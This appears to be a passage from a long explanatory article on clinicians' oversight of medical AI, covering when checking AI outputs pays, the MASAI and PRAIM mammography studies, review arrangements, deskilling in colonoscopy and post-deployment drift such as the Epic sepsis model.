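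Others defend trust in AI as more than a lack of checking. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, an international panel of experts agreed that trusting an AI means giving it discretionary power over a particular health care task. Discretion is the authority to decide what fixed rules leave open. For example, a doctor who once relied on experience to decide which frail patients needed extra support after leaving hospital may now use a risk score. The doctor expects the score to identify these patients well because that is its purpose.

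On this account, trust creates an obligation for the people who built the tool and invited doctors to use it, not for the software. They owe it to those doctors to make sure the tool works. *Intentional machines* (2022) similarly argues that we can reasonably speak of trusting AI systems because they embody human intentions. These arguments answer Hatherley's point about blame, because there is always a person to hold responsible. However, they also make trust in an AI look a lot like trust in its makers, whom the doctor has probably never met.

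Hatherley could accept everything Ferrario says about wasted effort and call it inefficient reliance, so their dispute doesn't affect how long Bob should spend on an X-ray. It matters more for what hospitals aim at and measure. If a hospital sets out to "increase trust in AI" and adopts Ferrario's definition, it will count less checking as success, even where doctors should check more. Researchers who use this definition can measure trust by timing how long doctors spend checking, but if Hatherley is right, they are measuring only reliance. And if doctors' trust places obligations on developers, a doctor misled by a bad tool has a legitimate complaint against the company.

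"Reliance" is a safer word than "trust" for most purposes, because it leaves open whether less checking is good. Ferrario and Loi point out that patients need doctors who do not trust AI completely. A patient relies on the doctor and the AI together, and the pair may be more reliable if the doctor questions suspicious outputs.

### When a check pays

Suppose a doctor will follow an AI's output unless a check gives a reason not to. If the output is wrong with probability *e*, the check corrects a wrong output with probability *d*, and each correction averts a harm *L*, then the average benefit of checking is *e* × *d* × *L*.

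A check can also do damage. If the output is right, the doctor may wrongly overturn it with probability *f* and cause a harm *M*, for an average loss of (1 − *e*) × *f* × *M*. And every check has a cost *c*, the value of the time and tests that could have gone to other patients. Altogether:

net value of a check = *e* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *e*) × *f* × *M* − *c*

As an illustration, take a check that corrects half of the wrong outputs and overturns 1% of the right ones. Either mistake does 100 points of harm to the patient, and the check takes up time worth half a point. If the AI is wrong 4% of the time, the check is worth making:

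0.04 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.96 × 0.01 × 100 − 0.5 = 2 − 0.96 − 0.5 = +0.54

If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, the same check does more harm than good:

0.02 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.98 × 0.01 × 100 − 0.5 = 1 − 0.98 − 0.5 = −0.48

Checking breaks even at an error rate of (*f* × *M* + *c*) / (*d* × *L* + *f* × *M*), which is 2.9% here. A faster check would lower this rate, but only to about 2%. Below that, even a check that took no time would do net harm, because the doctor would wrongly change too many correct outputs.

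These numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. A doctor would need roughly 500 outputs with confirmed diagnoses to distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 4% with reasonable confidence. Few doctors can collect that many for one tool, so most can't easily work out for themselves whether their checks are worthwhile.

A low error rate also doesn't by itself justify skipping checks if a few of the errors are disastrous. Suppose the AI is wrong 2% of the time, and 19 in 20 errors do 100 points of harm while the other does 2,000. The larger errors occur in only 1 in 1,000 outputs, but they raise the average harm per error from 100 points to 195.

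| Situation | Net value of a check |
| --- | --- |
| AI wrong 4% of the time | +0.54 |
| AI wrong 2% of the time | −0.48 |
| AI wrong 2% of the time, one error in 20 disastrous | +0.47 |
| The same, but the check never catches the disastrous errors | −0.53 |

The last row matters because people often defend a check by pointing to the worst thing that could happen, which is a good argument only if the check would prevent it. A doctor about to give a clot-dissolving drug should look for a bleed on the scan even if the AI rarely misses one, provided the doctor can see some of the bleeds the AI misses.

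The AI's average error rate can also obscure which outputs are worth checking. Suppose the AI is wrong in 20 of 1,000 outputs, and 16 of these errors are among the 200 outputs it marks as uncertain. With the original harms of 100 points, checking all 1,000 outputs loses 480 points. Checking only the 200 uncertain ones gains 516 points, because 8% of them are wrong, compared with 2% of all outputs.

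The formula leaves out what the doctor learns about the tool from each check. So a check that loses half a point today may be sensible in the first weeks with a new tool but is harder to justify after several years.

### MASAI: one radiologist instead of two

Breast screening already includes a time-consuming check, since European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Lång (2023) cites a meta-analysis suggesting that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about 2,300 second readings. At a minute each, those second readings would take a radiologist about a week, and they can also cause more false alarms.

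The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could identify which examinations are worth a second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

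The researchers first looked at safety in 80,033 of the women. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. In the full trial, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues counted 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without it, a reduction of 44.2%. That is about 1.2 readings per woman instead of 2.1. According to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, radiologists met to discuss unclear cases about equally often in both groups, so the work did not simply move into meetings.

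It took longer to find out whether women lost anything by this. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, published the results in January:

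| | With AI | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Larger interval cancers (stage T2 or above) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Gommers and colleagues set out to show that interval cancers would not rise by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The true effect could therefore range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, which would be about 0.3 more per 1,000 women. The result narrowly meets their standard, but it does not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

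The higher sensitivity is stronger evidence that women were no worse off, since chance is a less likely explanation for it (*p* = 0.031) and specificity did not fall. But every cancer found raises sensitivity, including any that would never have caused harm. Radiologists found 68 in situ cancers with AI and 45 without it. These have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some never would. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, nevertheless considers the benefit genuine, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes.

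The MASAI trial both removed most second readings of mammograms and gave the remaining readers help from AI. That help may have led them to find enough extra cancers to make up for those that second readers would have caught, so the trial does not show that a second reading of low-scoring mammograms is useless. In *Performance across different versions*, the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. Under MASAI's rules, only one radiologist would have read the other 13%. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%, so a software update alone could change how many cancers get a second reading.

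Two radiologists with AI might therefore find more cancers than one. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes tests of AI as an additional reader alongside two radiologists. This may improve detection, but radiologists still do all of the existing reading. MASAI's comparison is more useful for a screening programme without enough radiologists, and its results were favourable.

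### PRAIM: two readers, but less time on scans that look normal

Germany's PRAIM study followed 461,818 women at 12 sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI. The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal. It also flagged 1.5% as highly suspicious, but revealed this only if the radiologist judged the mammogram to be clear. An alert then showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The remaining examinations had no label.

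With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. They saw the alert in 2,233 examinations and changed their assessment in 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

These detection rates depend heavily on a statistical adjustment; the unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists used the AI viewer for mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom function. As a result, cancers were more common in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues tested their adjustment in several ways and found it robust, but MASAI avoided the problem by assigning women at random. Some of PRAIM's researchers also work for Vara, which makes the software.

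The radiologists divided their time roughly in line with the formula. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for mammograms tagged as normal, 30 seconds for those without a label and 99 seconds for those with a suspicious finding. If low-scoring mammograms in MASAI were also quicker to read, its 44% reduction in readings saved less than 44% of the reading time.

PRAIM also gives numbers for the value of a check, because radiologists kept reading the mammograms tagged as normal. In the AI group, reading these 154,891 mammograms led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. The average reading took 39 seconds, so even one reading of each would take about 1,700 hours, or 84 hours per cancer. Radiologists recalled 94 women without cancer for each cancer they found in these mammograms, compared with about six across the whole AI group.

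If radiologists had unlimited time, these checks would be worthwhile as long as finding one cancer early mattered more than avoiding 94 needless recalls. Many women would probably agree that it does, since a recall usually means more images and up to two weeks of worry, while a missed cancer can be fatal. But 84 hours is a lot of a radiologist's time, and the checks may not be worthwhile if other patients need it.

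The tag may also have made the checks less thorough. Among mammograms the software rated normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group, compared with 2.3 per 10,000 when neither radiologist used the AI viewer. The difference is barely larger than chance would explain, and the radiologists' choice of viewer could also account for it.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms that the AI tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 56.7% less reading, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% higher in the actual study. These results are encouraging, but they include only cancers that were found. The researchers still need two to three years of follow-up to learn how many cancers both the AI and the radiologists missed.

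### What happens to the saved time

Less checking is supposed to leave doctors with more attention for difficult cases. But hospitals might respond by giving them more patients, in which case doctors would end the day as tired as before and the difficult cases would get no extra time.

This may well happen in breast screening. Programmes already lack radiologists, and Eisemann and colleagues expect the workload to grow because guidelines now also recommend screening for women in their forties and early seventies. Gommers, quoted by AJMC, a health care news outlet, suggested that radiologists could turn to other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times. Neither study's published results show what radiologists did with the time they saved.

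However, seeing more patients can be a very good use of the time. Radiologists in MASAI's AI group did about 48,000 fewer readings than those in the other group. Doing these as second readings might have found around 21 cancers, based on the meta-analysis that Lång cites, and probably fewer because most would have been of low-scoring mammograms. With MASAI's procedure, the same number of readings could screen another 42,000 women and find about 270 cancers, at the trial's detection rate of 6.4 per 1,000.

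The real number would be lower, since cancer is less common in younger women. More screening also requires machines, staff and follow-up tests. But the gap is so large that new patients could easily gain more from the time than the original patients would lose.

The formula is the same whether the time goes to harder cases or to more patients, because *c* is the value of the time in either use. If a hospital wasted all the time, *c* would be zero and more checks would be worth making. Even then, the check in the earlier illustration would be worth only 0.02 points with an AI that is wrong 2% of the time.

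The sceptic is right to worry about the remaining checks, because each will catch fewer errors if managers keep adding patients until doctors have to rush. Suppose the AI is wrong 4% of the time and a rushed check takes half as long but corrects a quarter of the errors instead of half. The value of the check falls from +0.54 to −0.21, so the hospital would be better off skipping it. A hospital that uses AI to see more patients with the same staff therefore needs to keep enough time for the cases that doctors still check.

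## Review of each AI output by a clinician

A hospital that wants clinicians to keep checking some of an AI's work has to decide when they see the output and which cases they review. In case-level review, a clinician checks one output for one patient before it takes effect. People often call this keeping a "human in the loop", but the phrase covers several arrangements that let different errors through.

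### Five ways to arrange a review

| Arrangement | How it works | What the clinician can catch | What tends to slip through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI read alongside | The clinician sees the AI's marks while reading the scan | Marks on harmless features | Disease the AI did not mark |
| AI as second reader | A clinician and the AI read separately, and another clinician settles disagreements | Errors that only one of them makes | Disease that both miss |
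| AI sorting the queue | The AI determines which scans clinicians read, or in what order | Errors in the scans they read | Disease in scans the AI clears or moves down the queue |
| AI as a safety net | The clinician reads first, then gets an alert if the AI found something else | False alarms from the AI | Disease that both miss |
| Approval of a draft | The AI writes an order or note, and the clinician approves, edits or rejects it | Mistakes in the text | Whatever the draft leaves out |

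When the AI's marks are on the screen from the start, a clinician can easily inspect a false mark but has to search the rest of the image to find an unmarked cancer. In a study described in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), Taib and colleagues tracked where radiologists looked. In cases with a false mark, radiologists using AI looked at the image for 54 seconds, and those without it looked for 56 seconds. The researchers interpret this as a more superficial review, but the difference is small, and the radiologists with AI were better at recognising that these cases were clear (39% specificity, compared with 21%). The article suggests that the bigger danger may be a scan on which the AI marks nothing.

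Using AI as the second reader in a screening programme replaces one of the two radiologists who read each scan. Imperial College London reports a test on 115,973 old scans from the English screening programme, in which the AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the first human reader detected 7.54. The test measured what the AI could find, but in a working programme a radiologist would settle disagreements between the readers and would probably reject some of the AI's correct findings.

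Both the second reader and the safety net depend on the AI and the clinician missing different cancers. Suppose a radiologist misses 20 of every 100 cancers and the AI misses 15. If their errors are independent, together they will miss only 3. If the AI misses only cancers that the radiologist also misses, together they will miss 15, the same number as the AI alone.

Some evidence suggests that cases that are hard for AI are also hard for clinicians. Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a Dutch study in which radiologists read only the mammograms for which the AI's prediction was uncertain. This reduced their workload by 38% without changing how many cancers were found or how many women were recalled. But the lead researcher, Sarah Verboom, noted that radiologists also made more mistakes on these mammograms. Sending the hard cases to a human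 is still sensible, but it helps less than it would if humans found different cases hard.

A safety net can also be limited to one type of error. In Germany's PRAIM study, an alert could prompt a clinician to reconsider clearing a mammogram, but not to reconsider recalling a healthy woman.

Approving a draft is the arrangement that differs most from the others, because the clinician may never have formed their own view. Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, says that before renewing a prescription, a doctor should consider whether the patient's condition has changed, laboratory tests are overdue, side effects have appeared or a newly added drug interacts with the old one. A draft renewal can have the right drug and dose but mention none of this. To find out, the doctor has to open the record or talk to the patient, which takes much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

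Clinician review can also miss errors in AI-drafted notes. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* points out that doctors have to notice omissions and changes of emphasis that are not always apparent from the text. If a fluent summary leaves out chest pain, a doctor who reads it two hours after the visit may not remember that the patient mentioned it.

### The case for mandatory review

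The AMA is the most prominent defender of review by doctors. In June 2026, according to the AMA, its policy-making House of Delegates adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. According to *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026), the delegates want laws requiring any AI that diagnoses, prescribes or manages care with some autonomy to work within a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician. They also want its makers to provide auditable data on its safety and effectiveness.

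The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as getting the answer. The association developed this position in August in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework written with the Digital Medicine Society. It accepts that AI will take over individual tasks but argues that physicians must still combine the evidence with each patient's "circumstances, preferences, and goals", weigh competing risks and answer for the decision. Patients also need someone they trust to help them understand what the technology produces.

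These are good reasons to have a doctor involved in a patient's care, but they do not all support checking every output. Context is a strong reason to check an output if the doctor knows something the AI does not. Parker, the doctor in the lung clot case, could see that the patient looked well and knew that the patient feared blood thinners. A radiologist reading a screening mammogram usually does not meet the woman and sees much the same images as the software.

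Patients' wishes matter for choosing a treatment, but they do not affect whether a nodule is malignant. A doctor could discuss the options with a patient in depth without rechecking the AI's reading of the scan. A doctor can also be accountable for an output they have barely looked at. Their signature gives the patient someone to complain to after a mistake, but it does not prevent the mistake.

A more direct argument is that doctors sometimes sense trouble that the data do not show. A clinician writing for Advisory Board (2026) recalls acting on instinct for several patients when nothing "on paper" called for action, and believes that deferring to the data would have changed the outcome each time. Such cases happen, but doctors are likely to remember them better than the times when their instinct led to a pointless test, so someone would have to count both to know whether instinct helps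 overall.

The AMA's position is also less absolute than Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) suggests. The article reports that the association insists on humans in the loop, but the AMA's August framework gives physicians a role in defining where human oversight remains essential, which implies that it may not be essential everywhere. The AMA's October framework for agentic AI goes further. Its central principle, quoted in Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, is that an AI should earn clinical authority through evidence and that oversight can change as the evidence does. A hospital could reasonably conclude that a tool with an excellent record needs less review.

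### The case against relying on it

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *BMJ*, May 2026) begins with an endocrinologist examining a patient's thyroid by ultrasound. The doctor judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. To reject it, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the AI turns out to be right, treatment is delayed and the doctor may be liable.

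The doctor's incentives in this example differ from the patient's interests. Suppose 2 in 100 such nodules are cancerous. A doctor who mainly wants to avoid blame will biopsy all 100, since few patients complain about a biopsy that finds nothing. Whether 98 needless biopsies are worth it depends on how dangerous the two cancers are, but this doctor would do them either way. The AI then effectively makes the decision, although the doctor formally approves it.

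The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object in the *BMJ* that this assumes clinicians can reliably catch the errors of complex software while also looking after patients. They conclude that the arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

*Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) summarises a broader argument that Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues made in *The Lancet* in June. They call human oversight "symbolic" for three reasons. AI can magnify existing inequities on a huge scale. A single reviewer is unlikely to detect harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. And working constraints prevent clinicians from seriously questioning the outputs, especially in poorer countries where each clinician has an enormous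 number of patients. They want to treat AI as one voice in a clinical discussion, let communities suspend harmful systems and move liability to the organisations that build and deploy them.

A viewpoint in *JAMA* in August made the opposite argument against review. According to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, the viewpoint predicts that AI alone will provide better care in cognitive tasks than physicians, whether or not they use AI. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, who runs the health company Curai, wrote it with others, including researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. The Khoslas may well profit if this prediction comes true. The AMA also has an interest, because it represents physicians, whose work is at stake.

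These critics would want different remedies. More time and shared liability should improve review if it fails because doctors are rushed and hospitals avoid responsibility. But more time might make things worse if review fails because doctors overrule an AI that is more accurate than they are.

### How well the premises hold up

It is hard to dispute the critics' premise that clinicians generally lack time. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* notes that clinicians look after several patients at once and make hundreds of decisions a day. However, clinicians can still exercise judgment in a short review. PRAIM's radiologists were reading large numbers of mammograms, yet they kept their original assessment after more than half of the safety-net alerts and changed it after the rest, so they were evidently not just accepting whatever the software flagged.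 It probably helped that the alerts were rare.

The second premise is that clinicians can't recognise the AI's errors. The evidence from the experiments described earlier is mixed. In Cabitza's six studies, clinicians had some ability to tell right advice from wrong, but in Jabbour's study, their accuracy fell by 11 percentage points when they used a deliberately biased model.

Abulibdeh and colleagues are clearly right about one type of error, poorer performance for a particular group. Suppose a tool misses 10% of disease in most patients but 20% in one minority. A doctor who sees ten patients from that minority who have the disease can expect two misses instead of one. But if the tool missed 10% in that group too, about a quarter of such doctors would still see two or more misses by chance. No individual doctor could notice the problem, however careful they were, so someone has to add up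 results from many doctors to find it.

*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) usefully divides the work of checking an AI tool. A central body such as the FDA can check whether the tool works at all, the hospital can check whether it works there, and the clinician is supposed to judge whether it works for the patient being treated. The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II argues that too much of the current system depends on the clinician, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). His criticism seems right for the first two jobs, because a clinician seeing one patient at a time has neither the data nor the time to do them.

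Much of the evidence conflicts with a third premise, that clinicians will approve almost anything. Cabitza's participants rejected correct advice nearly twice as often as they followed it. Unlike the endocrinologist, they faced no paperwork or lawsuits, but Penda's clinical officers were treating real patients in Nairobi and still fully followed the tool's most serious warnings in only a fifth of the reviewed cases. Clinicians in these settings did not simply approve the AI's output, but they often rejected good advice.

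The fourth premise is that the AI does better alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities? (2026)*, in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, accepts that AI alone can beat people using the same AI on complex reasoning tasks. It adds that many participants in these studies had never used an advanced system and that the tasks cover only part of clinical practice. The second point matters more, because participants will gain experience. In a written case, someone has already examined the patient, asked the right questions and decided which findings to include. Removing the doctor would mean finding another way to do this work.

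The premise is therefore well supported for diagnosis from a complete file, and is likely to become better supported as models improve. It is much weaker when the file is incomplete or wrong. These studies hardly test cases in which a doctor overrules the AI because the patient does not match the record. A doctor who has the same information as the AI, and overrules it from a general feeling that it must be wrong, is much more likely to make the decision worse.

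### Four conditions, applied to a night shift

In a comment in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen set out what clinicians need for their review to protect patients. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists their four conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to plan for these conditions from a tool's purchase to its retirement, instead of depending on each doctor's vigilance.

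Consider a radiologist who works alone from 10pm to 8am and has 90 CT scans to get through. The hospital's AI moves suspected emergencies to the front of the queue and drafts a report on each scan. Phone calls and urgent procedures take two hours, which leaves 480 minutes. If an independent reading takes 8 minutes and approving a draft takes 2, the radiologist can read 50 scans properly and has to approve the other 40 drafts at a glance:

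50 × 8 + 40 × 2 = 480 minutes

Being more conscientious does not change this calculation. If the hospital's policy states that a radiologist reviews every report, that is true for all 90 scans, but the review gives much less assurance for 40 of them. Tiredness makes the problem worse, and AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, warns that clinicians may also become less vigilant if the software rarely makes mistakes.

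The radiologist also needs to know where the software fails. If it tends to miss small bleeds near the base of the skull, the radiologist can check there first, even in a two-minute review. A temporary doctor covering the shift may not know about this weakness, so the hospital should show the information on the screen as well as covering it in training.

A clinician's authority to reject an AI's output at night depends on the hospital's rules and on how colleagues react. A junior doctor may formally be free to reject the AI's report but have to wake a senior colleague to do so. Fear of being sued can also discourage doctors from rejecting AI advice. In November 2026 the AMA resolved to seek legal protection for doctors who do so, as NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports.

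A clinician's ability to intervene depends on timing, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the AI misses a small bleed and moves the scan to 85th place in the reading queue. The radiologist will reach it at about half past seven in the morning, recognise the bleed at once and have full authority to correct the report, but the patient will have waited all night. The error would be even worse if the software had already sent the stroke team a message that there was no bleed, because the team might have given a clot-dissolving drug.

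The hospital can fix some of this without hiring anyone. It can limit how long any scan waits, whatever the AI's ranking, and hold back the AI's message to the stroke team until the radiologist has looked at the scan. It can also reserve the 50 full readings for patients whose next treatment would be hard to reverse, and accept quick approval for the rest. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that institutions specify who reviews an output, when, with what information and with what power to reverse the decision. A hospital that tried to specify this for the night shift would quickly find that it was 40 readings short.

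Meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee good review. The physicians in Qazi's 2025 trial had training, more than 12 minutes per case and the freedom to ignore the AI, but errors planted in its output still misled them. Hospitals should treat the four conditions as a minimum and also test whether their doctors catch errors.

### Whether using AI wears away the skill

Reviewers also need to be able to read a scan without the AI's help. The *JAMA* paper predicts that this skill will decline, which would widen the gap between doctors and AI. AMA (2026) reports that 88% of physicians worry about skill loss, particularly among those with ten years or less in practice.

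The best-known evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that draws a green box around possible growths. They then used it for some colonoscopies and not others, depending on the date. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

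Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in 648 procedures done without AI. Sánchez gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points for the 6-point fall, which persisted after statistical adjustment. Budzyń and Romańczyk told *GI & Hepatology News* that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors.

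However, the study was not a randomised comparison of doctors who had and had not used AI. The two periods had different patients and fell in different seasons. In KIOS's *Research suggests doctors might quickly become dependent on AI*, the researcher Johan Hulleman objected that three months is a very short time to lose a skill that took decades to build. He suggested that differences in the patients' ages might explain the fall, and nobody knows how many growths there were to find.

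The results with AI switched on give another reason for doubt. According to Digitpatrox, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these procedures, also less than before AI was introduced. Perhaps their own searching had become so much worse that the AI could not make up for it, but the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Each of these smaller differences could be due to chance, so they can't settle the question.

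In June 2026, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, published a study that followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
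| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group showed a statistically significant change between the first and last phases. Of the experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better. This is somewhat reassuring, but the estimate is imprecise. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

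The two studies also addressed different questions. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. This would fit Romańczyk's own explanation, that doctors subconsciously wait for the green box and pay less attention. Doctors who pay less attention have not lost their skill, but the result for the patient is the same.

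An older experiment supports the idea that attention can fall without any loss of skill. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, asked 52 people with no medical expertise to look for clusters of tiny white specks in artificial images resembling mammograms. When participants knew that computer marks would appear after their first search, they covered less of the image in that search than when they had no such help. The effect appeared within a single experiment, so it can't have come from months of not using a skill.

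KIOS describes this experiment as showing that people do a worse job when help is available, which slightly overstates the result. The participants searched less, but they found more of the targets that the computer marked and did not find significantly fewer of those it missed. Expert radiologists may also behave differently. Still, the reduced searching is a concern for the safety-net arrangement, whose value depends on the first reading being as thorough as it would be without the AI.

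None of these studies measures how well doctors catch an AI's mistakes after using it for years, which is the skill that review needs most. The colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors search without AI. That ability could decline while a doctor's ability to spot the AI's false alarms does not, or the reverse could happen.

### Skills that doctors never acquire

All the doctors in the Polish and Norwegian studies had learned colonoscopy before they used the AI. Even the inexperienced Norwegians had done at least 100. The studies therefore can't show what happens to doctors who have the AI from their first day. Those doctors have no earlier skill to lose, so a before-and-after comparison would be of little use. Researchers would instead have to train some doctors with AI and others without it, then test both groups unaided.

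The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists found more polyps while the AI was on, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their odds of finding one were practically the same after the AI was turned off as before it was introduced. The AI's green boxes apparently helped them find polyps without teaching them much about doing so alone. This is tentative, because three of the seven did only 56 procedures between them in the last phase.

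Students may be especially vulnerable because they have less knowledge to check an answer against. Life.hu describes a study of 111 novice medical students in which misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, and their confidence was not a reliable sign of whether they were right. This makes it hard to study the problem by asking students, and those who have never worked without AI may not know what they haven't learned. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) discusses two studies of AI in medical students' learning, one of which followed students over time but relied on self-reports.

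An experienced doctor whose attention has slipped may need only some regular work without the AI, while a trainee needs enough unaided practice to learn the skill. But if the whole difference in Norway was due to the AI, inexperienced doctors who switch it off for practice will miss polyps in about 8 more of every 100 patients.

Training on old cases with known diagnoses avoids this problem, but it works better for reading scans than for handling a camera inside a patient. In live cases, hospitals could have trainees record a reading before they see the AI's. The trainee then practises on every case, and the patient still benefits from the AI. Supervisors should compare the first readings with the final diagnoses, to see whether the trainee is learning and to discourage the half-hearted search that Du-Crow and colleagues observed.

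## Measuring whether a tool still works after it is deployed

Clinicians who review one patient at a time can't see a slow decline in a tool's accuracy, for the same reason they can't see its poorer performance in a minority. For example, if a disease is present in 1% of scans and the share of cases a program finds falls from 90% to 80%, the program misses two cases in every 1,000 scans instead of one. System-level monitoring can reveal such a decline by combining results from many patients and comparing them with earlier ones.

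### Drift and its sources

Drift is a change in patients, equipment, practice or software that alters a tool's performance after deployment. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* distinguishes two kinds. In dataset drift, the inputs change, for example because a laboratory buys a new instrument that gives slightly different values. In concept drift, the inputs stay the same but their relationship to the outcome changes. For example, if a new guideline improves treatment, blood results that used to precede a death may now precede a recovery.

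*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* also names changes in how hospitals code diagnoses as a reason a tool can stop working. A risk score that counts earlier diagnoses of kidney disease will give wrong results if staff start recording the disease under another code, even though the patients are as ill as before.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong with some of the 17 in-house radiology programs that the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, has put into use. One program, which maps nerve pathways in the brain, suddenly stopped running because the description attached to a type of MRI scan had changed and the images no longer reached it. Another, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often crashed on the large, thin-sliced images from a new kind of CT scanner. Specialists then had to draw the outlines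 by hand, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44.

These failures were fairly easy to find because the programs produced no output. A failure is much harder to find when a program accepts unfamiliar images and returns a plausible wrong answer.

Software updates are another source of drift. Makers of mammography AI release them regularly, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, and an alert threshold that suited the old version may not suit the new one.

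Drift is possible but not inevitable. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but warns that the combinations came from many fields, so the figure does not show how many pathology tools will degrade.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of a tool that performed poorly after deployment is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, an electronic health records company. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked its scores for 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. The model sent alerts for 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

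Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63 in Michigan, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but they considered its definition of sepsis, which was based on billing codes, imprecise. The model may never have worked as well in Michigan as in Epic's own tests, so the gap is not evidence of drift. Nobody would have known about the gap without a local check.

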